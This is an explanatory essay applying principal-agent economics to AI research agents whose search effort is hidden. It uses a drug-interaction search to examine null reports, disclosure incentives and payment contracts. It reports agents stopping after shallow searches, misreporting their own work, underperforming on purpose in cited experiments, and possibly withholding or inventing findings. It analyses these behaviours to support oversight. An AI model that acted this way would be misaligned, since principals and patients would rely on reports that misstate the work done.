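# When to trust the report of an AI research agent whose effort cannot be seen

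## What is delegated and what the principal cannot see

An AI research agent is a language model that searches, reads, runs code and tests things in repeated steps, decides when to stop, and writes a report of what it found. People give such agents work they would otherwise do themselves or pay someone to do, such as literature reviews, searches of case files, statistical analyses and software tests. The person who requested the report must then decide whether to act on it, usually without having watched the work. Employers and clients have long had the same problem with people who work out of their sight, and economists have a well-developed theory of it.

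Suppose a hospital's drug-safety team holds 10,000 records, some of them adverse-event reports and others free-text clinical notes. Doctors want to start prescribing two drugs, A and B, together, so the team asks an agent whether any record reports an interaction between them. A few minutes later the agent answers, "None found." It may have looked up every brand name and common misspelling of both drugs and read every record that mentions either one. It may instead have searched for the two generic names, opened the first few hits and stopped. If a nurse once recorded a reaction under B's brand name, only the thorough search had a good chance of finding it. The team cannot tell from the answer which search the agent ran.

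### How a research agent works

The core is a loop. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a framework for training research agents, writes the history of a run after *t* steps as

$$H_t = \bigl(q,\ (\tau_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t}\bigr)$$

Here *q* is the question, and each step *i* adds a thought *τ* (text in which the model works out what to do next), an action *a* and an observation *o* (whatever the action returned). The agent can either send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of snippets, or open a page and get back a summary written with the query in mind. The model chooses each action based on the whole history so far, so a poor first choice of search terms can affect every later step. Commercial systems differ in speed and citation style, but according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), deep research agents increasingly share one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading,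 updating and synthesizing.

Agents also search by writing programs. *OpenSaC* (2026), a software library, lets the model write code that combines operations such as merging candidates and filtering passages, so that not every intermediate result has to go back to the model. With 10,000 records, the model has much less to read, because a short script keeps only those in which both generic names occur. The nurse's note then never reaches the model, and the quality of the answer depends on one line of the script.

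The agent decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the loop ends when the model produces a response that contains no request to use a tool. The software then returns the final text with the label "success", which means only that the model finished normally. Developers can cap the number of turns or the spending, but there is no cap by default. A run that hits a cap returns an error label and no final text, so the caller learns that the agent was cut off. An agent that gives up early by choice is still labelled "success". *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after a single shallow pass.

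An agent can also put in too much effort. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, warns that a research task with web search can drift into fetching another hundred pages if nobody caps the cost. While building the Claude app's research feature, Anthropic's engineers found that agents "struggle to judge appropriate effort" (*How we built our multi-agent research system*, 2025). They wrote rules of thumb into the instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten agents for complex research.

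Two outside settings influence the decision. One is called effort, which is confusing because the setting requests work and the agent may do less than it requests. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which providers count and bill the text a model reads and writes). At lower levels, the agent makes fewer tool calls. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for quick, high-volume tasks, Anthropic warns that the lowest level makes the agent more likely to miss a search, omit a check or finish early when its prompt is long. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium where its predecessor defaulted to high, so a developer who switched models without ever setting the level now gets a lower one. The drug-safety team, reading the agent's two-word answer, would have no reason to know that the level had changed.

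The other setting is a token budget for the whole run. In the version described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model sees a running countdown and paces itself by it. The worked example is a security audit of a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The agent runs two commands, writes a 6,000-token findings report and finishes having used 19,000 tokens. Anthropic made up these figures to explain the accounting, so they aren't evidence of how agents usually behave, but they show that a budget is a ceiling and that the agent need not use all of it. Anthropic also notes that changing the effort level on Claude Opus 5 does not reliably shorten its responses, so the length of a report is a poor guide to the work behind it.

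An agent's habits within these limits come largely from training, which for many research agents includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes the process as repeated "think—search—rethink" steps under sparse feedback, meaning that there are few scores compared with steps. Often only the final answer is scored, so training strengthens or weakens search habits only through their effect on that score. If a run that stops after two queries scores as well as one that stops after twenty, training does not favor the longer run, and a penalty for each query would favor the shorter one.

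### What reaches the principal

The loop leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs. Because tool calls pass through ordinary software outside the model, a log of them does not depend on the agent's own account. But the person who reads the report may not see all of the trace. Anthropic's loop lets a developer take every message or only the final one. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to models that work through hundreds of sources over tens of minutes, says the answer comes with a list of searches, pages opened and code calls, but the developer has to request the sources behind a search and the outputs of the code. The model's reasoning is even harder to obtain. Anthropic returns only a summary of it, never the raw text, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. A manager who receives the report as an e-mail attachment sees neither the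 trace nor the reasoning summary.

The agent cannot see all of the work either. Larger systems have a lead agent that splits the question among subagents, reads what they send back and decides whether to search further. A subagent returns only its final response, so the lead agent cannot see the work behind it, much as the drug-safety team cannot see the work of the whole system. In long runs, when the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent may write its account of the search from that summary.

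Sometimes a system's developers cannot see why it fails either. Users of Anthropic's research feature complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools. Anthropic reports that they could diagnose the problem only after adding full tracing.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why an AI agent knows more than its principal: it has seen material that the principal has not, nobody can readily infer its behaviour from its parameters, and it reveals its reasoning selectively or not at all. In a search task, the first of these is the easiest to address, since a log can show which records the agent opened. But somebody has to keep and read the log, and even a log of three hundred searches doesn't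 show whether those were the right searches to run.

### Principal, effort, moral hazard, audit

The *principal* is the person, organisation or AI system that sets the task and must decide whether to act on the report. In the example, it is the drug-safety team. *Effort* is the searching, testing and checking that the agent actually did. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) equates an AI agent's effort with computing and other costs. Computing is easy to track because providers meter it, but it is only a rough measure of effort, since an agent can use many tokens repeating a query that fails every time. Still, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web.

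*Moral hazard* arises when one party bears the burden of an action that another party wants but cannot observe. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a lawyer who pads hours and a researcher who falsifies data, and they expect AI agents to make the problem worse because so much of their work is "invisible" to the client. People disagree about whether AI agents have anything like a motive to shirk. Rauba and colleagues base their case on evidence that models acquire goals of their own. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda and point instead to imperfect training objectives, though they also cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed on purpose. Moral hazard can arise either way, because it requires only that something other than the principal's interest, such as a training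 score or a cost setting, governs how much work the agent does.

An *audit* is a check of whether the agent did the work as it reported. The team might read the trace, or have a pharmacist review some of the records that the agent claims to have read. Every audit takes time or money, so a principal who audited everything would save little by delegating.

### Four kinds of claim

How much a principal can check without an audit depends on what the report claims. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a property of the task, contrasting mathematical proofs, which anyone can verify mechanically, with open-ended research, which needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. But a single research report usually contains several kinds of statement, and these vary just as much in how easy they are to check.

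"I found X" is the easy one to check. Suppose the agent had answered that record 4,127 describes a severe bleed in a patient taking both drugs. The team can open the record, and if the bleed is there, it hardly matters whether the agent found it by diligence or by luck. The check only requires a pointer, such as a record number or a quotation. Without one, the report is no longer easy to check, which was its main advantage.

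The principal cannot check "I found nothing" by opening a record, because the claim is about all 10,000. Its value depends entirely on work that nobody saw. A report can list the search terms and the number of records read, which helps, but the principal must take that list on trust too. Someone who happens to know of the nurse's note can refute the null report in a minute, but nobody can confirm it that quickly. Null claims can also be part of other claims. Adding "only" to "two records describe an interaction" adds a null claim about the other 9,998.

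"I ran this test and it passed" is a claim about an event. The sample run in Anthropic's documentation ends with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The reader can check almost nothing from that sentence alone. If the report includes the code and the exact command, running the tests again may take seconds, and the principal can do that instead of trusting the agent's word that they passed. If the test took a week of computing, repeating it is impractical for most purposes. Re-running a test also does not show whether it was a good test. The agent in the drug case might say that it tried its filter on twenty records known to mention both drugs and that the filter caught them all. That report could be true and reassuring, but if all twenty records used generic names, the filter would still be untested on brand names.

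The agent may also report that "the estimate is Y", for example that 0.3% of patients on both drugs had a serious bleed. The reader can check the arithmetic if the report gives the counts, and can compare the figure with published ones. But the reader cannot tell from the number which patients the agent excluded, what it counted as serious, or how many other versions of the analysis it ran first. Running the agent again may well produce a different figure even if nothing was wrong, because, as Anthropic points out, agents take different paths from identical prompts.

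Graders, like readers, have difficulty telling what an agent failed to find. The model that Anthropic used to score its research reports checked, among other things, whether claims matched their sources, which tests what the agent found. It also scored completeness, defined as covering every aspect the user had asked about. A report could meet that standard and still miss the most important document.

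### Three faults that look alike

Return to "None found", and suppose that the nurse's note is in the files. At least three different things may have gone wrong.

The agent may have searched too little, trying the two generic names and stopping when it saw nothing. Its answer of "none found" would still be true, as it would be even if the agent had never opened a file. Whether the short search is a fault depends on what the team asked for or would have paid for. It isn't a fault if the team chose the lowest effort setting and wanted a quick look.

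The agent may have given a false account of its search. For example, it may write "I reviewed all 10,000 records and none describes an interaction" when the trace shows that it reviewed only forty. Researchers have caught agents making such misstatements. A *misreport* is any statement about the work or its results that the record of the run contradicts, whatever the agent's intent. An agent can misreport without lying if it writes from a summary of its own earlier steps or repeats a subagent's exaggerated claim.

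The agent may instead have tried and failed. It may have searched for every name and spelling, but the note was a scanned page on which the text-recognition software had garbled B's brand name. The trace would then support everything in the report. More effort of the same kind would not have helped, and a penalty for laziness would punish an agent that was not lazy. This kind of failure is not always clearly distinct from misreporting. If the agent opened a legible copy of the note and mistook the reaction for a symptom of the patient's illness, the trace contains text that contradicts the report, even though a tired pharmacist might have made the same mistake.

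Later events do not reliably distinguish these cases either. If no such note ever existed, even the quickest, most careless search gives the right answer, and nothing that happens on the wards afterwards will show the team how little work went into it.

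## What a report is worth when the effort behind it is unknown

"None found" should make the drug-safety team less worried about prescribing A and B together. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find a record of an interaction if the files held one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, calculates the change from two numbers. The prior, *p*, is the probability before the search that such a record exists. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that a search of a given effort finds the record if it exists.

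### The arithmetic of a null report

Suppose the team knows enough pharmacology to put the prior at 40%, and that 1,000 hospitals are in the same position. In 400 of them, the files contain a record of an interaction. A thorough search, with a detection probability of 90%, finds 360 of these records and misses 40. The 600 hospitals without a record also get a report of "none found", so 640 hospitals receive a null report, and 40 of them (6%) have a record. A cursory search, with a detection probability of 30%, finds 120 records and misses 280, so 880 hospitals receive a null report, and 280 of them (32%) have a record.

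In general,

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The numerator is the chance that the record exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance of a null report for any reason. The formula assumes that the agent reports whatever it finds and never reports a record that doesn't exist. It covers only whether a record exists, and two drugs may interact without anyone having written it down.

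A null report multiplies the odds that the record exists by (1 − *d*), which is a simpler way to state the same result. A null report from a thorough search cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, and one from a cursory search cuts them to seven tenths. An honest null report therefore never makes the record more likely to exist, but the team learns little from one that follows a cursory search.

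### How detection rises with effort

More searching raises the detection probability, but by less and less. The usual formula is

$$d = 1 - e^{-x}$$

where *x* is effort in suitable units. It comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked out for the US Navy how likely a patrol was to find a submarine after sweeping a given length of track. If the sweeps fall at random, more and more of them cross water that the patrol has already searched.

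Suppose an agent opens records at random and keeps no list of those it has read. Each opening has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the one record that matters, so the chance of having missed it after *n* openings is about exp(−*n*/10,000). The chance of having found it reaches 30% after about 3,600 openings and 90% after about 23,000, so the thorough search takes about six and a half times as much work as the cursory one. Reaching 99% takes about another 23,000. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) uses the same curve for product tests, whose conclusive results arrive at random at a constant rate.

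Real searches can do better or worse than the curve. An agent that keeps a list and never reopens a record has a 50% chance of having opened the right one after 5,000 readings, compared with 39% for the random searcher. But an agent that looks only for generic names will never find the nurse's note that uses B's brand name, however long it runs. If a fifth of such records use names the agent never tries, its detection probability cannot exceed 80%, and even an unlimited search that finds nothing leaves a 12% chance that a record exists. The team therefore cannot infer *d* from a token count, but it can estimate it from data, for instance by planting records and counting how many the agent finds.

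### When the principal does not know which search was run

If the team thinks the search was 70% likely to have been thorough and 30% likely to have been cursory, the average detection probability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. The formula then gives a 16% chance that a record exists.

A null report is itself some evidence about effort, because cursory searches come back empty more often than thorough ones. On hearing "none found", the team should therefore lower its probability that the search was thorough from 70% to 63%. Averaging the two earlier answers with the original weights (70% of 6% plus 30% of 32%) gives 14%, which is too low because it leaves out this evidence.

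Whether 16% is low enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Herresthal describes a decision maker by a safety standard, the lowest probability of safety at which she would keep a product on the market. A standard of 90% means that correctly withdrawing a dangerous product is worth nine times as much to her as correctly keeping a safe one. The drug team would likewise tolerate a 10% risk if it thought that prescribing the drugs together despite a recorded interaction was nine times as bad as keeping them apart for no reason. Call the tolerable risk *r*. Rearranging the formula gives the detection probability that the team needs:

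$$d \ge \frac{p-r}{p(1-r)}$$

With a prior of 40% and a tolerance of 10%, a null report is reliable enough only if the search had at least an 83% chance of finding its target, if the target exists. The average chance across the two possible searches reaches 83% only if the thorough one is at least 89% likely. So a team that is 70% or even 85% confident that the agent was diligent should still not rely on the null report.

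Below that confidence, the report is worth nothing for this decision because it doesn't change what the team does. The team would have kept the drugs apart before the search, when the risk was 40%. It still does so if the agent finds an interaction, and also if the agent finds nothing, because the risk is then still 16%. Now suppose the team knows the search was thorough, and prescribing the pair scores +1 when no interaction is on record and −9 when one is. Acting on null reports then gains an average of 0.6 − 9 × 0.04 = 0.24 per search. This gain shrinks to zero as confidence in the thorough search drops from 100% to 89%.

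The following table changes one number at a time from the starting case, in which the risk after a null report is 16%.

| Number changed | Lower value | Risk after "none found" | Higher value | Risk after "none found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (40%) | 20% | 7% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that the search was thorough (70%) | 50% | 21% | 90% | 10% |
| Detection by a thorough search (90%) | 80% | 19% | 100% | 12% |
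| Detection by a cursory search (30%) | 10% | 18% | 50% | 13% |

The prior matters most, followed by the chance that the search was thorough. The quality of the thorough search matters surprisingly little. Even if a thorough search never missed anything, the risk would still be 12% if the team were only 70% sure the agent had run one. A hospital that buys a more capable agent without learning more about what the agent did mostly improves the quality of the thorough search, which lowers the risk only a little.

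Whether effort matters also depends on the prior. If the prior is below about 14%, even a search known to be cursory brings the risk under 10%. If it is above about 53%, even a search known to be thorough leaves the risk above 10%. Between those values, the decision depends on how hard the agent looked.

### When the agent chooses what to disclose

All of this assumes that the agent reports everything it finds. If it leaves out one finding in ten, the effective detection probability of a thorough search falls from 90% to 81%, and the risk after a null report is 11%, just over the team's limit. People do withhold findings. Herresthal cites a Cochrane review (a systematic review of medical evidence), which concluded that the drug company Roche withheld trial data on its influenza drug Tamiflu to make it look more effective.

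According to a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, people should gain nothing by withholding information. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, credits it to Grossman and to Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only those above 3.8 show their grades. An employer will then guess that a student who doesn't has an average of about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the employer's guess for the remaining students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 show their grades too. This continues until the employer assumes that any student who withholds a grade has the worst possible one, and nobody gains by withholding.

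If research agents behaved this way, the team would hardly need to ask for traces. Agents with good traces would attach them, and the team would assume that an agent reporting only "none found" had barely looked. But the argument holds only if the students have grades, the employer knows they have them, and the students can prove them without effort or expense. Every student must also want to be told apart from those with lower grades, and according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), this preference is missing in many settings.

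The employer must also respond to every small improvement in its estimate. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that someone with only a few actions to choose from doesn't do this, and that some information can then stay hidden. For example, the employer might hire anyone whose expected average is at least 2.8. If all students keep silent, the employer expects 3.0 and hires them all, including those with 2.0, so no student has a reason to speak. The drug team is in the same position as this employer because it can only prescribe the pair or not.

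Disclosure may also have a cost. Smith presents a version in which a fixed cost worth 0.1 grade points keeps the bottom tenth of students silent. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when the cost varies from case to case, full disclosure can persist unless costs are large enough to outweigh the benefits. Attaching a log takes an AI agent almost no effort, so disclosure costs are probably not the main reason to doubt the argument here.

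A better reason is that the agent may have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that their firms could release without commercial harm. In the model that Smith's lecture draws from that paper, a manager may have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager knows nothing or has bad news. Their estimate falls between the ones they would make in each case, so managers with bad news do better by staying silent.

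By Smith's formula, if 20% of the students have no grades yet and cannot prove it, those with averages below about 2.62 keep silent, and the employer infers that same average from silence. That is 31% of the students who have grades. Even if only 5% have no grades, 18% of the rest keep silent.

The drug team will get many more honest reports of "none found". With a prior of 40%, a thorough and honest agent returns nothing 64% of the time. Because "none found" is the most likely honest answer, the team can't treat it as a sign of concealment. An agent that found nothing also can't prove that there was nothing to find.

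Uncertainty about the amount of evidence has a similar effect. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can leave out the early weeks but cannot alter the later ones. Investors don't know when trading began, so even a long record may omit worse early results. The length of the record is still informative in Jiang's model, because a fund with a short history cannot produce a long record. The same could be true of a research agent's log if the agent can shorten the log but cannot invent entries.

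When agents also choose the test, theory predicts that they will choose a crude one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who can pay to generate evidence of quality, and predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) reaches a similar result for a sender whose tests often produce no evidence and who can pretend that a successful test produced none. This sender picks a test that reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. By this reasoning, someone who wants approval and can choose the tests can be expected to offer evidence like "all tests passed".

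The evidence on whether people behave as these models predict is mixed. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. But outside the laboratory, managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites a statistical study of earnings forecasts that found the standard models cannot explain how often they do it. He suggests that managers may care about their reputation or fear lawsuits. An AI agent that will never deal with the same client again may have neither reason to volunteer bad news.

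Choice also affects reports that do contain findings. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which one party proposes a policy and another approves or rejects it. Each policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the other party. Because *x* averages 1, a randomly chosen policy benefits both on average. If the proposer instead picks his favorite of four policies, *x* averages 2.08. The other party then loses on average, and should reject the proposal if it cannot evaluate it.

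Refusal also has a downside. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the other side can evaluate the proposal, Ali and colleagues calculate that 84% of proposals would benefit both sides but only 34% win approval. A reader who sees one estimate and doesn't know how many versions of the analysis the agent tried is in much the same position as the side deciding whether to approve a proposal. This problem is separate from the false positives that come from running many tests.

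### When gathering evidence is costly and hidden

In Dye's model, whether someone has evidence is a matter of chance. The results change when the agent chooses how much evidence to gather, as a research agent does, and several economists have found that the principal can be better off not watching the agent's effort.

Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, studies a biased researcher who pays for a series of experiments and can report them selectively. The researcher decides how many to run before seeing any results, and the reader can verify whatever he reports. When the reader cannot see how many experiments were run, the researcher runs more than he would if the reader could, and reports them all. He does so because a reader who expects twenty experiments and sees fifteen assumes that the other five went badly, even if the researcher ran only fifteen. The researcher is worse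 off, but society may gain from the extra research. A rule that forces researchers to disclose all their results can therefore do harm by removing the pressure to run so many. Henry also identifies cases in which the researcher does withhold evidence, and disclosure rules look more attractive in those cases.

Herresthal assumes that testing is free up to a deadline and that the company and the regulator both want a dangerous product withdrawn, though the regulator has a higher safety standard. Tests sometimes settle whether the product is safe, and inconclusive results slowly lower confidence in it. Suppose both sides start 95% sure that the product is safe, and the regulator's standard is 90%. If the regulator can see the testing, a company with a much lower standard stops when confidence drops to 90%, because after more inconclusive results the regulator would withdraw the product. If testing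 is hidden, the company can continue until the deadline, report any proof of danger and otherwise keep quiet. Both sides then gain, because the extra tests sometimes reveal a danger that both want to know about.

Hidden testing helps the regulator only if the two standards are far apart and the regulator is inclined from the start to keep the product. If the standards are close, the company would have tested until the deadline anyway, so secrecy only lets it hide inconclusive results that would have changed the regulator's mind. The gain also disappears if the company wants approval regardless of the truth. When hidden testing does help, the regulator does even better if it sees the results some of the time, just rarely enough that the company keeps testing.

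The drug team starts out disinclined to approve, because it puts the chance that the files hold no interaction at 60% and wants 90%. In Herresthal's model, such a decision maker can approve after hearing of no danger only if the tests were likely enough to reveal one. With the team's numbers, the detection probability must be at least 83%, the same as the null-report formula requires. Unlike the drug team, the decision maker in the model can be confident that the agent kept testing, because tests are free and the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

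*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are free. Its sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible regardless of the truth, pays more for more precise evidence, and pays a fee to have any result certified. If the receiver can see how much evidence the sender gathers, the sender gathers none, because good and bad news balance out on average, so evidence cannot raise the expected estimate, and a sender who has visibly not looked cannot be hiding anything. If the receiver cannot see this, the sender may be unable to resist looking in the hope of good news, and the receiver learns something. The receiver therefore does at least as well when the gathering is hidden, and sometimes better.

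This sender gathers crude evidence, with at most two possible results, one good enough to certify and one not. This remains true however easy evidence becomes to gather, as long as it takes some effort, because the sender has no use for finer detail and ignores the receiver's use for it. If the same holds for AI agents, cheaper computing alone will not make their searches as detailed as their principals would like.

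Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that free certification is the worst case for the receiver. The sender then gathers no evidence and has that certified, to avoid the suspicion that silence would bring. A moderate fee is better for the receiver if evidence is cheap enough. When both evidence and certification are expensive, the sender gathers no evidence and certifies nothing.

Despite these results, a principal should still ask for the trace. The models assume that disclosed evidence is genuine, and Whitmeyer and Zhang say explicitly that their sender cannot falsify it. A sentence in an agent's report has no such guarantee unless a log or a quotation backs it up. In the models, the receiver also knows what the sender wants and what evidence costs the sender, so it can work out how much effort to expect without seeing any. A principal who sets the agent's payment may know part of this, but the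 drug team knows neither what the agent's training rewarded nor which effort setting applied. If the team assumes that 95% of such searches are thorough, it will read "none found" as an 8% risk and start prescribing, but the risk is 21% if only half of them are.

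## Paying for a search that nobody can watch

If the drug-safety team could give the agent a reason to run the thorough search, it would not need to guess which search the agent ran. The usual reason is money. Economists have worked out which payments make hidden effort worthwhile to the agent and how much more those payments cost than a wage for observed work. The agents in their models want money and dislike effort, so whether the results apply to AI agents depends on what replaces money.

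### The incentive constraint

This example keeps the earlier numbers: a 40% prior that the files hold a record of an interaction, a 90% chance that a thorough search finds any such record, and a 30% chance that a cursory one does. A thorough search costs the agent $6, and a cursory one costs nothing. The team announces how it will pay, and the agent then chooses a search. The team sees only the report and any record it points to. The team cannot fine the agent, a restriction economists call limited liability. Many agents have no money to lose, or would refuse a contract that put it at risk.

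A flat fee doesn't work, because the agent collects it whichever search it runs. The payment has to depend on something that a thorough search makes more likely, and a find that the team can verify by opening the record is one such event. It happens in 36% of thorough searches (40% × 90%) and 12% of cursory ones. If the bonus is *B*, the agent prefers to be thorough when

$$0.36B - 6 \ge 0.12B$$

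This is the incentive constraint. Thoroughness raises the chance of a bonus by 24 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 6/0.24 = $25. The team pays it 36% of the time, for an average of $9 per search. Writing *c* for the extra cost of thoroughness, *p* for the prior, and *d*<sub>T</sub> and *d*<sub>C</sub> for the two detection probabilities,

$$B \ge \frac{c}{p\,(d_T-d_C)} \qquad\text{and, at the smallest such bonus,}\qquad \text{expected pay} = \frac{c\,d_T}{d_T-d_C}$$

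The agent's effort costs $6, so it keeps $3 on average. This surplus, the agent's rent, equals what the agent would earn from a cursory search (12% of $25), because the team has to leave it at least as much as it could get by shirking. If cursory searches never found anything, the rent would be zero. It would also be zero without limited liability, because the team could charge the agent $3 to take the job. A check that revealed the agent's effort would be worth up to $3 a search to the team, which would no longer have to pay the rent.

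The team could instead pay for any report that later proves correct, including a correct "none found". This seems fairer, since an honest agent finds nothing 64% of the time and then earns nothing under the first rule. A thorough search gives a correct report 96% of the time, because it is right in all the cases without a record (60%) and finds the record in another 36%. A cursory search is right 72% of the time. The difference is again 24 points, so the payment must again be $25, but the team now pays it 96% of the time, for an average of $24. That is $15 more than under the first rule, and the extra money gives the agent no more reason to search thoroughly, because it goes to correct null reports on files without a record, where a cursory search earns the same payment.

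| Prior | Event that earns the payment | Smallest payment | Chance if thorough | Chance if cursory | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Verified find | $25 | 36% | 12% | $9 | $3 |
| 40% | Correct report | $25 | 96% | 72% | $24 | $18 |
| 4% | Verified find | $250 | 3.6% | 1.2% | $9 | $3 |
| 4% | Correct report | $250 | 99.6% | 97.2% | $249 | $243 |

At a prior of 4%, a thorough search raises the chance of a find by only 2.4 percentage points, so the bonus must be $250. Expected pay for finds stays at $9, since the team pays ten times as much a tenth as often. Paying for correct reports makes little sense at this prior, because almost any report is correct.

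The $250 bonus has two drawbacks that are not reflected in its average cost. A diligent agent would earn nothing from 96% of its searches, and a risk-averse one would want extra pay to accept that. For the bonus to work, the agent must also share the team's estimate of the prior. If it thinks that only 2% of such files hold a record, it will expect thoroughness to raise its average bonus by $3 at a cost of $6, and it will shirk.

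Rents can stop worthwhile searches from happening. On the scale used earlier, where correctly prescribing the two drugs together is worth one unit, a thorough search gains the team 0.24 units. If the team could watch the agent, it would pay $6 for the search, which would be worthwhile if a unit were worth more than $25. If the team can't watch, the search is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than $37.50 with a bonus for finds, or more than $100 with a payment for correct reports.

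The gap is wider when the agent can choose any level of effort instead of one of two. Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, studies a buyer who pays an expert for verifiable evidence about which of two states of the world is true. The expert chooses a search intensity *q* between 0 and 1 at a cost of *kq*²/2, and finds the evidence with probability *μq*, where *μ* is the chance that the state it is looking for is the true one. With a bonus *W*, the expert's best choice is *q* = *μW*/*k*. Inducing a given *q* therefore takes a bonus of *kq*/*μ*, and the expected payment is

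$$\mu q \times \frac{kq}{\mu} = kq^2$$

which is twice the cost of the effort. As in the drug case, the bonus rises as the state becomes less likely, but expected pay does not. Because effort costs the buyer twice as much as it costs the expert, the buyer settles for half as much of it as he would want if he could watch, unless search is cheap enough to make full effort worthwhile.

Zou also asks which evidence the expert will look for. Evidence for the less likely state is worth more to the buyer because it would change his decision. But an expert with a private hunch prefers to look for evidence that supports it, because that evidence is the most likely to earn a bonus. When searching takes little effort, the buyer can accept this and should reward evidence for either state equally. The expert then searches so thoroughly that even a failure to find the expected evidence is informative.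 When searching takes more effort, the buyer does better by rewarding evidence for only one state, even though both matter equally to him. At the point where the best contract changes, the chance that he pays a bonus falls from about 73% to 45%, which makes up for the larger bonus and the less accurate decisions.

### Finds that nobody can check

All these bonuses depend on the agent being able to prove its find. Suppose instead that the team pays $25 for the sentence "the files describe an interaction", with no record number. An honest, thorough agent earns $3 after its costs, while an agent that writes the sentence without opening any files earns $25. Raising the bonus makes inventing a find more attractive.

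Paying only for claims that later prove right helps, but a bonus for finds alone still isn't enough. An agent that always claims an interaction without searching is right 40% of the time and earns $10 on average. The team must also pay for correct null reports, to give an agent that found nothing a reason to say so. If a correct null report pays *n*, honest and thorough work earns 9 + 0.6*n* − 6. This must be at least $10 to match claiming without searching, so *n* must be at least $11.67, which raises expected pay to $16. Requiring a record number brings expected pay back to $9, saving the team $7 a search.

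In *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, Shao and Fang (2025) solve a general version of this problem. Their agent chooses among several levels of effort. Its search reveals either the truth or nothing, and it submits an answer either way. They prove that if both sides eventually learn the truth and payments cannot be negative, the principal loses nothing by paying only for correct answers. Their incentive constraint excludes the payment for the agent's default guess, the answer it would give after a failed search, because the agent can earn that payment without searching. Another constraint makes the default guess the one the principal would want from an agent that knows nothing. In the drug case, the $11.67 keeps the default guess at "none found".

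### When hidden effort costs nothing extra

If the team can fine the agent, it can avoid the extra cost even when the agent has no evidence to show. Suppose the team pays $11.67 for a null report that proves right, charges $25 for one that proves wrong, and pays nothing for a claimed find. A thorough agent earns an average of $7 from correct null reports (60% of $11.67) and loses $1 on wrong ones (4% of $25), leaving $6, which exactly covers the cost of its effort. A cursory agent also earns $7, but it loses $7 in fines because it misses the record in 28% of cases. An agent that reports "none found" without looking loses an average of $3. The contract works like a warranty because only an agent that searches thoroughly can accept it without expecting to lose money.

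*Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) proves a much more general result. The agent can choose any kind of investigation, with more informative ones costing more, and then sends the principal a message that nobody can verify. Both later observe the truth, and payment can depend on the message and the truth together. The principal can then get the agent to carry out any investigation she likes and report the findings honestly. If the agent doesn't mind risk and can face large enough penalties, the principal pays no more than she would if she could watch the investigation.

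Under any such contract, the agent chooses which message to send, and each message is a bet on what is true. The principal sets the stakes so that the investigation she wants is the one that best prepares the agent to bet. She can then lower the pay until it just covers the agent's costs. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that this works even if the agent can quit after seeing its findings. An older solution, in which the agent in effect buys the project from the principal, generally fails in that case, because an agent that gets bad news will quit.

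Limited liability prevents the principal from lowering pay far enough. In the drug case, the team could add $25 to every payment so that none is negative, but it would then pay $31 on average. If the agent could earn $25 elsewhere, this would waste nothing, because the team would have to pay $31 anyway. Whitmeyer and Zhang similarly find that when only two states are possible, hidden learning costs the principal nothing extra if the principal doesn't ask for too much of it, given what it costs the agent and what the agent could earn elsewhere. Hidden learning also costs more when the agent dislikes risk, because the principal has to compensate it for risky pay.

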